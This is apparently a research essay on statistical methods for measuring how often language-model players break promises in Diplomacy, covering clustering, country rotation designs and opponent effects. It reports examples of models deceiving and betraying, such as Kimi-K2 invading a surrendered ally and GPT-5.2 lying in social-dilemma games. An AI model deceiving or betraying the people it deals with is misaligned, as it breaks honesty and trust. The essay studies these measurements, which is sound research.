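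Miller advises sampling whole clusters when estimating variance from part of a dataset. In Diplomacy, that means labelling every promise in some of the games, because labelling a handful from each game would leave too few pairs of promises from the same game to estimate their correlation well.

### Published values

Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for promises in Diplomacy, though someone could probably estimate one from the public results of Duffy and colleagues.

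Whether the 16-point gap in betrayal rate between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 is significant depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of promises made in the same game. The gap is significant only if the standard deviation between games is below 15 points, or below 12 points under the stricter Tukey's test. With 50 promises per game, these limits correspond to a ρ of about 0.07 and 0.04. At the 0.1 assumed in the example, the gap would not be significant.

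Other evaluations have reported intraclass correlations, though for different kinds of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured them among maths problems built from the same template and among programming tasks from the same code repository. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents each research question many times, usually 64. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests knowledge of industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Zheng and colleagues' study of budget discussions is the only one of these in which the models interact.

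| Study | What one cluster contains | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu, SWE-bench Verified | Programming tasks from one repository | 0.007 to 0.073 for most systems |
| Zheng and colleagues | Eight copies of a model that talked to one another | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Repeated attempts at one question | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Repeated attempts at one question | 0.50 to 0.71 |
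| Qiu, GSM-Symbolic | Variants of one maths problem | About 0.74 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Questions about one maintenance rule | 0.87 to 0.91 |

Results are much more strongly correlated across near-copies of a question than across distinct tasks with a common background. Promises in a Diplomacy game are closer to distinct tasks, since they concern different partners, provinces and years. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore a more plausible guess than 0.7, but it is still a guess. The true value may also differ between models, as the correlation on the programming tasks varied about tenfold between systems.

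Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of reliability, because it means an agent gives consistent results when it repeats a question. In a betrayal study, a high ρ within a game means that additional promises from that game add little information.

### Calculating a better interval

With only eight games, the best and simplest method is to calculate one betrayal rate per game and treat the eight rates as the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends one summary number per independent run as a safe default. It calls the mistake of counting correlated observations as independent "pseudoreplication". In the example, the standard error is the standard deviation of the rates divided by the square root of the number of games, or 16.7 / √8 = 5.9 points. The interval is again ±14 points, and the calculation requires no assumption about m or ρ.

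The drawback of averaging the rates from each game is that a game with five promises counts as much as one with 50. Suppose a model breaks 40% of its promises in seven games with 50 promises each, then breaks all five of its promises in a game that ends early. The average of the eight rates is 47.5%, but the model broke only 40.8% of all its promises. Researchers should decide before they see the results whether to weight every game equally or every promise equally.

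Clustered standard errors allow for correlation while keeping the rate per promise. Miller gives this formula for n scores s with mean s̄:

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different promises from the same game. Each product is positive if the model kept both promises or broke both, which increases the standard error, and negative if it kept one and broke the other, which reduces it. If promises within games are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the naive standard error. If they are perfectly correlated, each game counts as a single observation. Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1 to 3.05 times the naive ones on three reading and maths tests.

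Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, advises clustering on "the unit of randomization". In a reading test that unit is the passage of text, and in Diplomacy it is the game, because researchers start new games and collect whatever promises the players make in them.

Miller's tests had at least 250 clusters each, and the formula is less reliable with eight. In the example, it gives a standard error of 5.5 points, while the per-game method gives 5.9. Multiplying 5.5 by the standard 1.96 gives an interval of only ±11 points. Intervals calculated this way from eight games of equal size would contain the true rate about 89% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

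Resampling whole games, also known as the cluster bootstrap, has the same weakness. A computer draws eight games at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recalculates the betrayal rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is convenient for complicated measures, such as the gap between a model's betrayal rates for two types of promise. But Qiu tested how often such intervals contained the true score and found that they fell well short with few clusters:

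| Data | Clusters drawn | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 50 | 97% |
| Maths problems | 20 | 93% |
| Maths problems | 10 | 85% |
| Programming tasks | 8 | 91% |
| Programming tasks | 4 | 82% |
| Programming tasks | 2 | 53% |
| Programming tasks | 1 | 0% |

With one cluster, every resample is identical and the interval has no width at all.

A multilevel model jointly estimates the overall betrayal rate and how much that rate varies between games. The beta-binomial model, for example, draws each game's betrayal rate from a bell-shaped or skewed distribution, then treats each promise in the game as independently broken with that probability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this model as more principled than dividing the sample size by the design effect, which corrects only the variance. Other multilevel models can also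 account for the type of promise or the country.

However, a multilevel model still estimates the variation between games from the games in the study. If the true ρ is 0.02, about one in six studies with eight games of 50 promises each would, by chance, show no more variation between games than if the promises were independent. A standard multilevel model would then estimate ρ as zero and give an interval that is too narrow. A Bayesian version can avoid this by starting from a plausible range for ρ, but with so few games the result will partly depend on the range the researcher chose.

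Qiu briefly reviews corrections for small numbers of clusters. One, CR2, enlarges the clustered standard error to make up for its downward bias. For games of equal size, it gives the same result as analysing one rate per game, so it is mainly useful when sizes differ. Another, the wild cluster bootstrap, assumes a true rate, randomly reverses the sign of each game's deviation from that rate, and checks how often the result is as extreme as the real one. With five games there are only 32 patterns of signs, and each is as extreme as its mirror image, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 6%. A significant result at the 5% level therefore requires at least six games.

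Tests that compare two models by shuffling games between them have a similar limit. With three games per model, there are 20 ways to divide the six games into two groups of three. As Zheng and colleagues note, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 0.10, even if the models behaved completely differently. Four games per model lower it to 0.03.

Research of this kind often has few clusters. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measures deception in messages that contain promises, using five trials of 20 rounds for each set-up. If each trial is one cluster, a 95% confidence interval for a single set-up has four degrees of freedom and extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

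If all eight games happened to be unusually peaceful, the data would not show it, and none of these corrections could make up for the games that were not played. A study can get around this by taking ρ from earlier games and multiplying the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. When Qiu did this for ordinary accuracy scores, between 93% and 98% of intervals contained the true score, even with very few clusters. The method needs a good earlier estimate of ρ, and Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 clusters. It also assumes that ρ is similar in the old and new data, which is risky when the model or its opponents have changed.

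### Pairs of players overlap

Betrayal involves two players, so treating each pair of countries as a cluster works when pairs play separately. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), for example, studies two-player games and calculates its intervals by resampling whole pairs.

The 21 pairs of powers in a game of Diplomacy overlap. For example, ten of the other 20 pairs share a member with France–Germany. If Germany attacks France, it has fewer units with which to keep its promises to Russia, so the results for France–Germany and Germany–Russia are related. Some standard errors allow for shared members, but they are usually valid only if pairs with no member in common are independent, which is not true in Diplomacy. If England and France combine against Germany, Russia may face less resistance in the west, which gives Austria and Turkey a reason to cooperate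 against Russia.

Players in the same game are not separate observations either. Suppose one model plays all seven countries in eight games and makes 50 promises as each country in each game. The researcher has 2,800 promises but only eight clusters, and therefore seven degrees of freedom. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating any group of interacting models as one observation, regardless of its size.

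Recording all seven players can still make each game more informative, because two promises by France probably have more in common than one by France and one by Turkey. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 between promises by the same player and 0.03 between promises by different players. One player's 50 promises are then equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, and all 350 promises in the game are equivalent to about 23. If the correlation were 0.1 between all promises, the 350 would be equivalent to fewer than ten.

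When two models play in the same game, the researcher can subtract one model's betrayal rate from the other's and treat each game's difference as a single observation. This removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered both rates equally, such as an unusually hostile game, but not the effect of the countries the models played.

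## Unequal starting countries

A model might break 45% of its promises as Austria and 35% as England even if it is equally treacherous in both games, because Austria is in the middle of the map with rivals on three sides, while England is an island. If a study doesn't account for this, the effect of the starting country can be mistaken for a difference between models.

### How the countries differ

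At the start, Austria, Germany and Russia each border three other countries by land, France and Italy each border two, Turkey borders one and England borders none. Countries without a shared land border can soon reach each other by sea or through neutral provinces. For example, England and France face each other across the Channel, and Austria and Turkey usually meet in the Balkans. Players call England, France and Turkey the corner countries because enemies can approach them from fewer directions.

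Russia starts with a fourth unit, but the advantage is reduced because Russia has to defend both the far north and the Black Sea. Josh Burton, a hobbyist who analysed thousands of games played by email, notes in *The Statistician* that Russia is the only country that can't guarantee itself a neutral supply centre in the first year, so it has to negotiate for one.

The largest set of human results comes from Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, who collected 156,468 games to train a Diplomacy program. Some were on other maps, but about three quarters of those on the standard map allowed private messages. This table adds the number of land neighbours to their figures:

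| Country | Land neighbours | Won | Shared a draw | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 3 | 4.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| England | 0 | 4.6% | 43.7% | 29.1% |
| France | 2 | 6.1% | 43.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany | 3 | 5.3% | 35.9% | 40.4% |
| Italy | 2 | 3.6% | 36.5% | 40.2% |
| Russia | 3 | 6.6% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Turkey | 1 | 7.2% | 43.1% | 26.0% |

(In the remaining games, the country survived but another one won. "Eliminated" is the likely meaning of the column that Paquette and colleagues label "defeated". Their wins add up to 37.7%, although they give a total of 39.9%.)

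Position seems to matter more for survival than for victory. Austria was eliminated in nearly half of its games, and France in about a quarter. The three corner countries were about a quarter more likely to share a draw than the other four. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* found them almost 50% more likely to do so in a much smaller sample, and suggests that corner countries are harder to eliminate.

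The ranking of the countries by wins depends on who is playing and whether they can talk. Turkey won most often in the data of Paquette and colleagues. Russia won most often in Burton's 5,492 full-press games (8.3%), and France in his 4,878 no-press games (13.0%). A contributor to the forum thread *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* counted 37,831 games on webDiplomacy and found Russia just ahead of Turkey. Italy won least often in all four sets.

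Seeing such differences takes a lot of games. Agar's *What Exactly Are Your Chances Of Winning?* lists wins by year in British postal games. Germany had three of the six wins in 1971, seven of 22 in 1972 and seven of 51 in 1973. The map was the same each year, so most of that decline was probably chance.

### Figures for language models

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports results by country for several language models. GPT-5.4 played against copies of itself, and each of the other models played against GPT-5.4. Games stopped after at most 20 phases. These are the average numbers of supply centres, with 95% intervals:

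| Country | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4.38 ± 1.34 | 3.20 ± 0.56 | 2.50 ± 0.89 | 1.75 ± 1.07 |
| England | 4.12 ± 0.82 | 2.90 ± 0.41 | 2.38 ± 0.63 | 2.88 ± 0.29 |
| France | 4.50 ± 1.09 | 3.50 ± 0.70 | 3.12 ± 0.70 | 2.88 ± 0.29 |
| Germany | 5.12 ± 0.95 | 3.78 ± 0.64 | 2.88 ± 0.82 | 2.62 ± 0.44 |
| Italy | 4.50 ± 0.77 | 3.20 ± 0.30 | 3.14 ± 0.35 | 3.00 ± 0.00 |
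| Russia | 5.12 ± 1.52 | 2.80 ± 0.30 | 3.14 ± 0.35 | 2.88 ± 0.29 |
| Turkey | 5.12 ± 0.95 | 2.80 ± 0.66 | 1.86 ± 1.24 | 1.25 ± 0.97 |

The paper describes ten games per country, but some of the averages are only possible with seven, eight or nine games. The GPT-5.4 column is the best evidence for comparing countries, because the same model played all seven countries. Its averages range from 4.12 to 5.12 centres, but the intervals extend about one centre either way, which is too wide to rank the countries.

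Final totals also need to be compared with each country's starting total. Claude finished with an average of 2.8 centres both as Russia and as Turkey. But Russia starts with four centres and Turkey with three, so Claude lost an average of 1.2 centres as Russia and only 0.2 as Turkey.

These figures measure success rather than honesty. Duffy and colleagues tracked promises only for models playing France, so their betrayal rates don't cover the other six countries.

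### Why position changes the opportunity to betray

A country with many neighbours needs more agreements about borders and has more chances to gain by breaking them. The models that Duffy and colleagues tested betrayed neighbours more often than distant countries, so a country's position probably affects its betrayal rate.

Suppose a model breaks 60% of its promises to neighbours and 20% of its promises to everyone else. As Austria, it makes 70% of its promises to neighbours, so it breaks 48% of its promises overall (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%). As England, it makes 40% of its promises to neighbours, so it breaks 36% overall, even though it treats each kind of partner the same way in both games.

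Some neighbours are also more tempting to betray than others. Burton describes a line that divides the map's 34 supply centres into 17 in the north and west and 17 in the south and east. Units on one side can easily hold off attacks from the other. A northern country therefore tends to win by taking nearly every centre on its own side, plus one or two beyond the line.

England won 7.0% of the games in Burton's data, but only 3.0% of those in which Germany survived and 10.1% of those in which Turkey survived. This difference doesn't prove that Germany's survival prevents an English victory, since a winning player will usually have conquered nearby countries anyway. But an English player who wants to win has good reason to break a promise of peace to Germany eventually, and much less reason to attack Turkey, so a model playing England can look loyal by making many promises to Turkey.

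Russia's position also affects the timing. When human players can talk, they often agree to leave several provinces near Russia empty, and Russia needs someone's cooperation to gain its first neutral centre. A model playing Russia will probably make more promises about particular provinces in the first year than one playing England, and the next set of orders will show whether it kept them.

### When each model always plays the same country

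If each of the seven models played the same country in every game of a study, no number of games would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the country.

A simple equation shows why. Write a model's betrayal rate in one game as

rate = μ + α(model) + β(country) + chance

where μ is the overall average, α is the amount by which the model differs from other models, and β is the amount by which the country differs from other countries. Suppose model A always plays Austria and breaks 45% of its promises, while model B always plays England and breaks 30%. Perhaps A is 15 points more treacherous and the countries are alike. Or perhaps the models are alike and Austria adds 15 points. Both explanations predict exactly the same data. A thousand games would measure the 15-point gap very precisely, but would not explain it.

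The models can swap countries for half of the games to test whether the model or the country is responsible for A's rate. The rate would stay at 45% if the model is responsible and fall to 30% if the country is.

### Fixed and random countries

The simplest solution is to have every model play the same country, as Duffy and colleagues did with France. Any constant effect of playing France then cancels when researchers compare two models, but the results describe only play as France.

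Fixing the country also removes little noise on average. In the human games reported by Paquette and colleagues, differences between countries account for only about 0.3% of the variance in winning and 3% of the variance in elimination. These shares are the intraclass correlations with countries as the clusters. Most of the variation comes from what happens in the game, and it remains when the country is fixed. France is a better choice than most because it is fairly safe. The variance in whether a player is eliminated is about 17% lower for France than for a randomly chosen country.

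The corresponding figures for betrayal are unknown. But suppose the standard deviation of betrayal rates is 6 points between countries and 15 points between games played as the same country. Drawing countries at random then raises the overall standard deviation to √(15² + 6²), or 16.2 points. A study would need about 16% more games to be as precise as one that used a single country, which seems a modest increase for a result that covers every country.

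Assigning countries at random is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many repetitions of the study. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an ongoing league for language-model players, assigns countries this way and hides the players' identities so that none can recognise an ally from an earlier game.

In a single small study, though, the draw of countries is likely to be uneven. A model that plays eight games misses two of the seven countries on average and has a 2.4% chance of playing all seven. Even with 20 games, it has a 30% chance of missing at least one. A difference between two models might arise because one played Austria three times and the other never did.

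### Seven games: each model plays each country once

Rotation prevents this by assigning each country equally often. When one model faces six copies of another, it can play every country once in seven games, and researchers can repeat the set. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a human player who faced six copies of a program in 35 games, five as each country, and did the same with two other programs.

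Rotation works equally well with seven different models. The models are numbered from 0 to 6, and so are the countries, in alphabetical order from Austria (0) to Turkey (6). In game g, also numbered from 0 to 6, model i plays country i + g, or i + g − 7 if the sum is 7 or more. Model 0 plays Austria, then England, then France, and so on, while model 1 starts with England and ends with Austria. In this arrangement, called a Latin square, each model plays each country once and every game includes all seven models.

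A complete rotation takes seven games, so the number of games per model should be a multiple of seven. Playing 21 games per model instead of 20 adds only one game and balances the countries exactly.

The weakness of this rotation is that the models keep the same order around the list of countries, so whenever model 0 plays France, model 1 plays Germany. If model 1 is an unusually aggressive neighbour, that will affect model 0's results as France. Some pairs of models are also neighbours more often than others. Models 0 and 2 share a land border in three of the seven games, but models 0 and 1 in only two.

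### Forty-two games: each pair in every pair of countries

Six different rotations solve this problem. Number them k = 1 to 6, and let model i play country

k·i + g (modulo 7)

in game g of rotation k, where "modulo 7" means the remainder after dividing by 7. For k = 1, this is the rotation already described. This table shows the first game (g = 0) of each rotation:

| k | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
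|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
| 2 | Austria | France | Italy | Turkey | England | Germany | Russia |
| 3 | Austria | Germany | Turkey | France | Russia | England | Italy |
| 4 | Austria | Italy | England | Russia | France | Turkey | Germany |
| 5 | Austria | Russia | Germany | England | Turkey | Italy | France |
| 6 | Austria | Turkey | Russia | Italy | Germany | France | England |

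For each following game, every model moves one country down the alphabetical list, and the model that played Turkey moves to Austria. The 42 games put every ordered pair of models in every ordered pair of countries exactly once. The proof takes two lines:

1. If different models i and j play different countries a and b, then k·i + g ≡ a and k·j + g ≡ b (modulo 7), and subtracting gives k(i − j) ≡ a − b.
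2. Because 7 is prime, i − j has an inverse modulo 7, so exactly one k satisfies this (and it isn't 0, because a ≠ b), and then g ≡ a − k·i is the only possible g.

Model 2 plays Turkey (6) and model 5 plays England (1) in the game where k(2 − 5) ≡ 6 − 1. This gives k = 3 and g = 6 − 3 × 2 = 0, which matches the table.

The formula would fail for a game with six players, since 6 isn't prime. With k = 2, models 0 and 3 would receive the same country, because 2 × 3 is divisible by 6.

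This balance requires at least 42 games, because two models can occupy 42 ordered pairs of countries and each game covers only one of them. In the 42-game design, every two models play countries that share a land border in exactly 14 games, so no model has an easier set of neighbours than another.

There are 5,040 ways to assign seven models to seven countries (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Playing all of them would put each pair of models in each pair of countries 120 times. It would also balance groups of three or more, which the 42 games do not, because they include only a fifth of the 210 ways to assign any three models to countries. A researcher studying three-way alliances might therefore want a larger design, but for comparing models in pairs, the other 4,998 assignments only repeat combinations that the 42 games already include.

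A study of two models can use the same schedule by filling the other five places with copies of one standard opponent. Rotating the countries does not remove the effect that the choice of opponents has on the results.

### Analysing rotated games

In a complete rotation, each model plays every country once. The country effects β therefore add the same amount to every model's average and cancel when researchers subtract one average from another. Researchers don't need a statistical correction for them.

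Correcting for the starting country still reduces the standard error, because the analysis otherwise treats predictable differences between countries as chance variation. The usual correction is to include the country as a fixed effect, which means estimating a separate β for each country along with the differences between models.

In the 42-game design, with the same standard deviations of 15 points between games and 6 points between countries, the difference between two models' average betrayal rates has a standard error of 15 × √(2/42), or 3.3 points. This assumes that the two models' rates within a game are independent, apart from the countries they play. Leaving out the country effects would inflate the standard error by about 9%. A regression that includes them, fitted to the 42 differences (one per game), gives a 95% interval of about ±6.6 points.

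A simpler method needs no regression. The researcher averages the difference over each rotation of seven games, which cancels the country effects, then treats the six averages as the data. However, with only six observations, the interval widens to about ±8.4 points.

The seven countries should also have equal weight in a model's average behavior, because the rules assign them by lot. Pooling all promises gives more weight to countries that survive longer, because they make more promises.

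Adjusting scores for country sometimes makes little difference. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* reports that a program averaged 26.6% in 116 games against people before this adjustment and 26.9% after it. But researchers can't know how much the adjustment matters until they make it, and the calculation takes almost no effort.

Results must be adjusted when players can join and leave as they like. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a tournament in which some players played seven games and others more than 50. Its ratings correct for the strength of the opponents and the countries each player received. Such corrections usually assume that a country gives every player the same advantage. Using human data to estimate that advantage would also be risky, because the countries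 rank differently even between groups of human players.

### When the difference between models depends on the country

One model may be more treacherous than another as Austria but not as England. Statisticians call this a model-by-country interaction. The larger it is, the less results from playing as France apply to other countries. If there is no interaction, the gap between two models is the same in every country, so testing them only as France is enough to measure it.

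The supply-centre figures in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* are ambiguous on this point. Among the three models that faced GPT-5.4, Claude does best as France, followed by Gemini and then GPT-OSS, which is also their order over all seven countries. As Russia, however, Claude comes last.

A test for an interaction between model and country compares the gap between two models across countries. Claude finished 0.94 centres ahead of Gemini as Turkey and 0.34 behind it as Russia, a change of 1.28 centres. Combining the four intervals gives a margin of about ±1.5 centres on that change, so it could easily be chance. The evidence is even weaker because this is one of the largest changes in the table.

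An interaction is hard to detect because it is a difference between two differences, and each of the four averages comes from only some of the games. In the 42-game design, each model plays each country six times. With a standard deviation of 15 points between games, the standard errors are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two models over all countries | 15 × √(2/42) | 3.3 points |
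| Gap between two models in one country | 15 × √(2/6) | 8.7 points |
| Change in the gap from one country to another | 15 × √(4/6) | 12.2 points |

Measuring the change as precisely as the overall gap would take 14 times as many games, or 588 instead of 42. If the change is only half as large as the overall gap, detecting it with the same statistical power quadruples the number again, to 2,352 games. A researcher who cares about only two countries could have the two models swap those countries and never play the others, which would take 168 games instead of 588.

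Searching for interactions after the games have been played is particularly unreliable. Seven models form 21 pairs, and so do seven countries, which allows 441 comparisons. Even if no interaction existed, about 22 of them would be significant at the 5% level.

A better approach is to choose one comparison in advance and combine similar countries. For example, a researcher could test whether the gap between two models is larger in Austria, Germany and Russia, which have three land neighbours each, than in the other four countries. The 42-game design gives each model 18 games in the first group and 24 in the second. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is then 6.6 points, about half of what it is when comparing two single countries.

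## Opponents and model versions as sources of variation

A model's betrayal rate also depends on the other six players, and rotating the countries doesn't change who they are. A model may break half of its promises to an opponent that gives in and almost none of its promises to one that retaliates. A measured rate therefore describes how a model behaves with particular opponents. A conclusion about the model alone requires either games with more varied opponents or assumptions that need checking.

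### Kimi-K2 against a weak and a strong opponent

Duffy and colleagues describe two episodes in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. In the first, Kimi-K2, playing France, invaded Italy, played by Devstral-Small, even though Italy had already given in. Kimi-K2's ultimatum in autumn 1906 had threatened to take Venice and Trieste within a year if Italy refused. In its diary, Kimi-K2 later justified the invasion as preparation for further expansion.

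In the second, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. In autumn 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's three original supply centres, in return for a ceasefire. Turkey could still have defended itself, but Kimi-K2 agreed. Russia took Constantinople, moved against Ankara and eliminated Turkey by autumn 1905. Kimi-K2 accepted defeat politely and passed intelligence to o3.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 somehow assesses its opponents and adapts to their strength. That may be right, but two examples aren't enough to estimate the opponent's effect. The country, the year and the military situation all changed along with the opponent. France was expanding and Turkey was under attack, and a player under attack tends to make concessions whoever the attacker is. The published prompts also identify players by country, not model, so Kimi-K2 could have judged o3's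 strength only from its messages and moves.

Four sets of games would separate these explanations, with Kimi-K2 playing as France and as Turkey against each of Devstral-Small and o3. If the pattern is real, Kimi-K2's published betrayal rate of 51.2% may be a poor guide to how it treats a strong opponent, because most of the opponents in the study were small models.

### The same model with different partners

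Shi and colleagues systematically varied the partners in *When Agents Lie*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five on six simple games. Each agent wrote a private plan before announcing an action, and after each of the ten rounds it rated how much it trusted each of the others. It saw those ratings when it planned the next round.

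In 18 conditions, all five agents were copies of one model. In the other 108, one or two agents ran on a different model from the majority. Each condition had 20 trials.

Shi and colleagues conclude that deception is not a fixed property of a model. Among copies of itself, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in the game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, and 96.7% in the game where diners split a restaurant bill. Llama's rate ranged from about 10% to 98.6%. This variation comes from the games, since the partners were always copies. The mixed groups show what different partners can do:

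| Model and game | Among copies of itself | Alone among four agents of another model, announcing first | The same, announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with Claude, restaurant bill | 96.7% | 21% | 27% |
| Claude with GPT-5.2, lowest effort | 0% | 60% | 13% |
| Llama with GPT-5.2, shared fishing lake | 10% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama with GPT-5.2, shared pool of money | 88% | 93% | 86% |

(For mixed groups, the paper gives "deception rates", which are apparently the share of announcements broken.)

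In the second row, Claude was perfectly honest among copies of itself but broke most of its announcements when it spoke first among GPT-5.2 agents. It was more honest when it spoke last, perhaps because it had already heard what the others intended. The first three rows show some of the largest shifts in the study, but each mixed figure comes from only 20 groups, so the exact values are uncertain. In the last row, changing the partners made almost no difference.

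A lower rate doesn't always mean kinder behaviour, either. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish whether its partners were copies of itself or of Claude. With its own copies, it kept announcing the cheap dish. With Claude, both models soon began announcing the expensive dish truthfully, so GPT-5.2 became more honest but no more cooperative.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much partners matter. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models always cooperated with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. When they played against a small model that usually defected, they soon defected too.

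*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found much less adaptation. Six players paid into a shared pool, and a catastrophe might destroy their savings if the pool missed its target. When the other five players were scripted to pay nothing, the target was out of reach and any contribution was wasted, yet none of the five models tested stopped contributing altogether. The number of partners may matter less than who they are. Shi and colleagues' companion study of single-round games found that lying rates changed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three and groups of five.

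### The social relations model

Psychologists face the same problem with people. A child who often gets angry in the playground may have a short temper or may have playmates who provoke them. *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* describes a study that dealt with this by observing each child with every other child in a small group.

The usual tool for such data is the social relations model, which Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, describes as a model for interactions between two individuals, who may be people, animals or organisations. Applied to Diplomacy, it divides the rate at which model i breaks its promises to model j into parts:

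rate(i to j) = μ + actor(i) + partner(j) + pair(i, j) + noise

Here μ is the average rate over all models. The actor effect is how much more often model i breaks promises than the average model, whoever receives them. The partner effect is how much more often other models break promises to j than to the average model. The pair effect is the part of i's rate toward j that μ and these two effects don't explain, and the noise is chance variation between games.

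Suppose models break 40% of their promises on average. Model A breaks promises 8 points more often than average, models break promises to B 5 points less often than average, and A breaks promises to B 7 points more often than those two differences imply. A's expected rate towards B is then 40 + 8 − 5 + 7 = 50%. If A breaks 56% of its promises to B in one game, the extra 6 points are noise.

A disposition corresponds to the actor effect, which Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, calls a person's "consistent disposition" to perceive or treat others in a certain way. The Kimi-K2 episodes could reflect more than one kind of effect. If Kimi-K2 gives in to o3 but most models don't, that is a pair effect. If most models give in to o3, that is a partner effect, and the episodes are better evidence about o3 than about Kimi-K2. A partner effect is plausible because o3 had good relations with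 other players in the main benchmark.

To separate these effects, several actors must each meet several partners. Each pair must also meet more than once to separate the pair effect from noise.

### What each line-up can measure

| Line-up | What model A's average rate contains, apart from noise |
|---|---|
| A against six copies of D | μ + actor(A) + partner(D) + pair(A, D) |
| Seven copies of A | μ + actor(A) + partner(A) + pair(A, A) |
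| A against six different models | μ + actor(A) + the average of six partner effects + the average of six pair effects |

When Duffy and colleagues compare models A and B, the partner effect of Devstral-Small cancels because both models faced it, but the pair effects don't. If pair effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, they alone give the estimated difference between A's and B's dispositions a standard error of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. Playing more games against the same opponent doesn't reduce this error, but using six different opponents would reduce it to about 6 points.

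Fixed opponents are cheap to run, give every model the same test, and let anyone repeat the test years later if their weights are public. But if they are weak, they may offer more opportunities for betrayal than strong opponents would, and punish it less.

With seven copies of one model, every promise comes from the model under study and every country gets equal weight. However, the model's rate includes its own partner effect, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A has an actor effect of +5 percentage points and a partner effect of −10, perhaps because it is good at making betrayal look unwise, while model B has effects of −5 and +10. If the average is 40% and there are no pair effects, seven copies of A break 35% of their promises and seven copies of B break 45%. But against any shared opponent, A's rate is 10 points higher than B's.

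Huynh and colleagues point out another weakness of games between copies of one model. The copies may cooperate because each responds to the others or because each follows a fixed rule, and the results can look identical. Such games are still the right test for someone who plans to run many copies together.

Mixed tables, where every player is a different model, are the best way to measure an actor effect. The 42-game rotation uses mixed tables and also balances the countries. *CoopEval* (2026) tests every possible match-up of its models in simpler games. *Four Bridges* ran 392 games per prompt version, balanced so that each of eight models held the secret information equally often and faced each of the other seven equally often.

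Even in a balanced schedule, no model plays against itself, so each faces a slightly different set of opponents. The most treacherous model, for example, faces less treacherous opponents on average than the other models do. Standard formulas for the social relations model correct for this.

They also correct for having few partners, which makes actors look more different than they are because some of the pair effects remain in each actor's average. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, gives an example with six people in which the variance of the estimated actor effects is 1.77. It rises to 2.11 when only four people are used at a time, and the forecast for an unlimited number of partners is 1.31.

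Diplomacy fits the statistical model imperfectly. A country that makes 40 promises in a game makes fewer than seven per partner on average, so the rate for one pair in one game is very noisy. The statistical model also has no term for third parties. If Germany's attack forces France to abandon a promise to Italy, the equation includes only France's broken promise, not the attack that caused it. Seven language models is also a small sample, so an actor effect measured among them might change if stronger or more vengeful models joined.

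It is possible to estimate such effects without playing every combination. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied a short game in which a detective knows who the killer is and must convince a villager, while the killer denies it. They gave each of ten models one score for deceiving (m), one for disclosing (d) and one for detecting (v), and modelled the killer's chance p of winning as

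log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

These 30 scores give predictions for all 1,000 ways to fill the three roles. The researchers played 140 of those combinations, 100 times each. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula's squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%. This is encouraging, but every combination they played had the same model in at least two of the three roles. Diplomacy has seven players and many more ways for them to affect one another, so a formula this simple would probably fit it less well.

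### A developer's models are a small sample

Many public claims are about "Claude" or "GPT" rather than a particular version. For a claim about a developer's whole family of models, the sample consists of versions. Games are clustered by version, just as promises are clustered by game, so another hundred games with the same version provide very little evidence about how the next version will behave.

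Suppose that betrayal rates have a standard deviation of 8 points between versions in the same family and 15 points between games played by the same version. A researcher compares two families, with k versions of each and n games per version. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × [8²/k + 15²/(kn)])

More games reduce only the second term. With three versions per family, the results are:

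| Games per version | Standard error of the family difference |
|---|---|
| 8 | 7.8 points |
| 20 | 7.1 points |
| 42 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 6.6 points |
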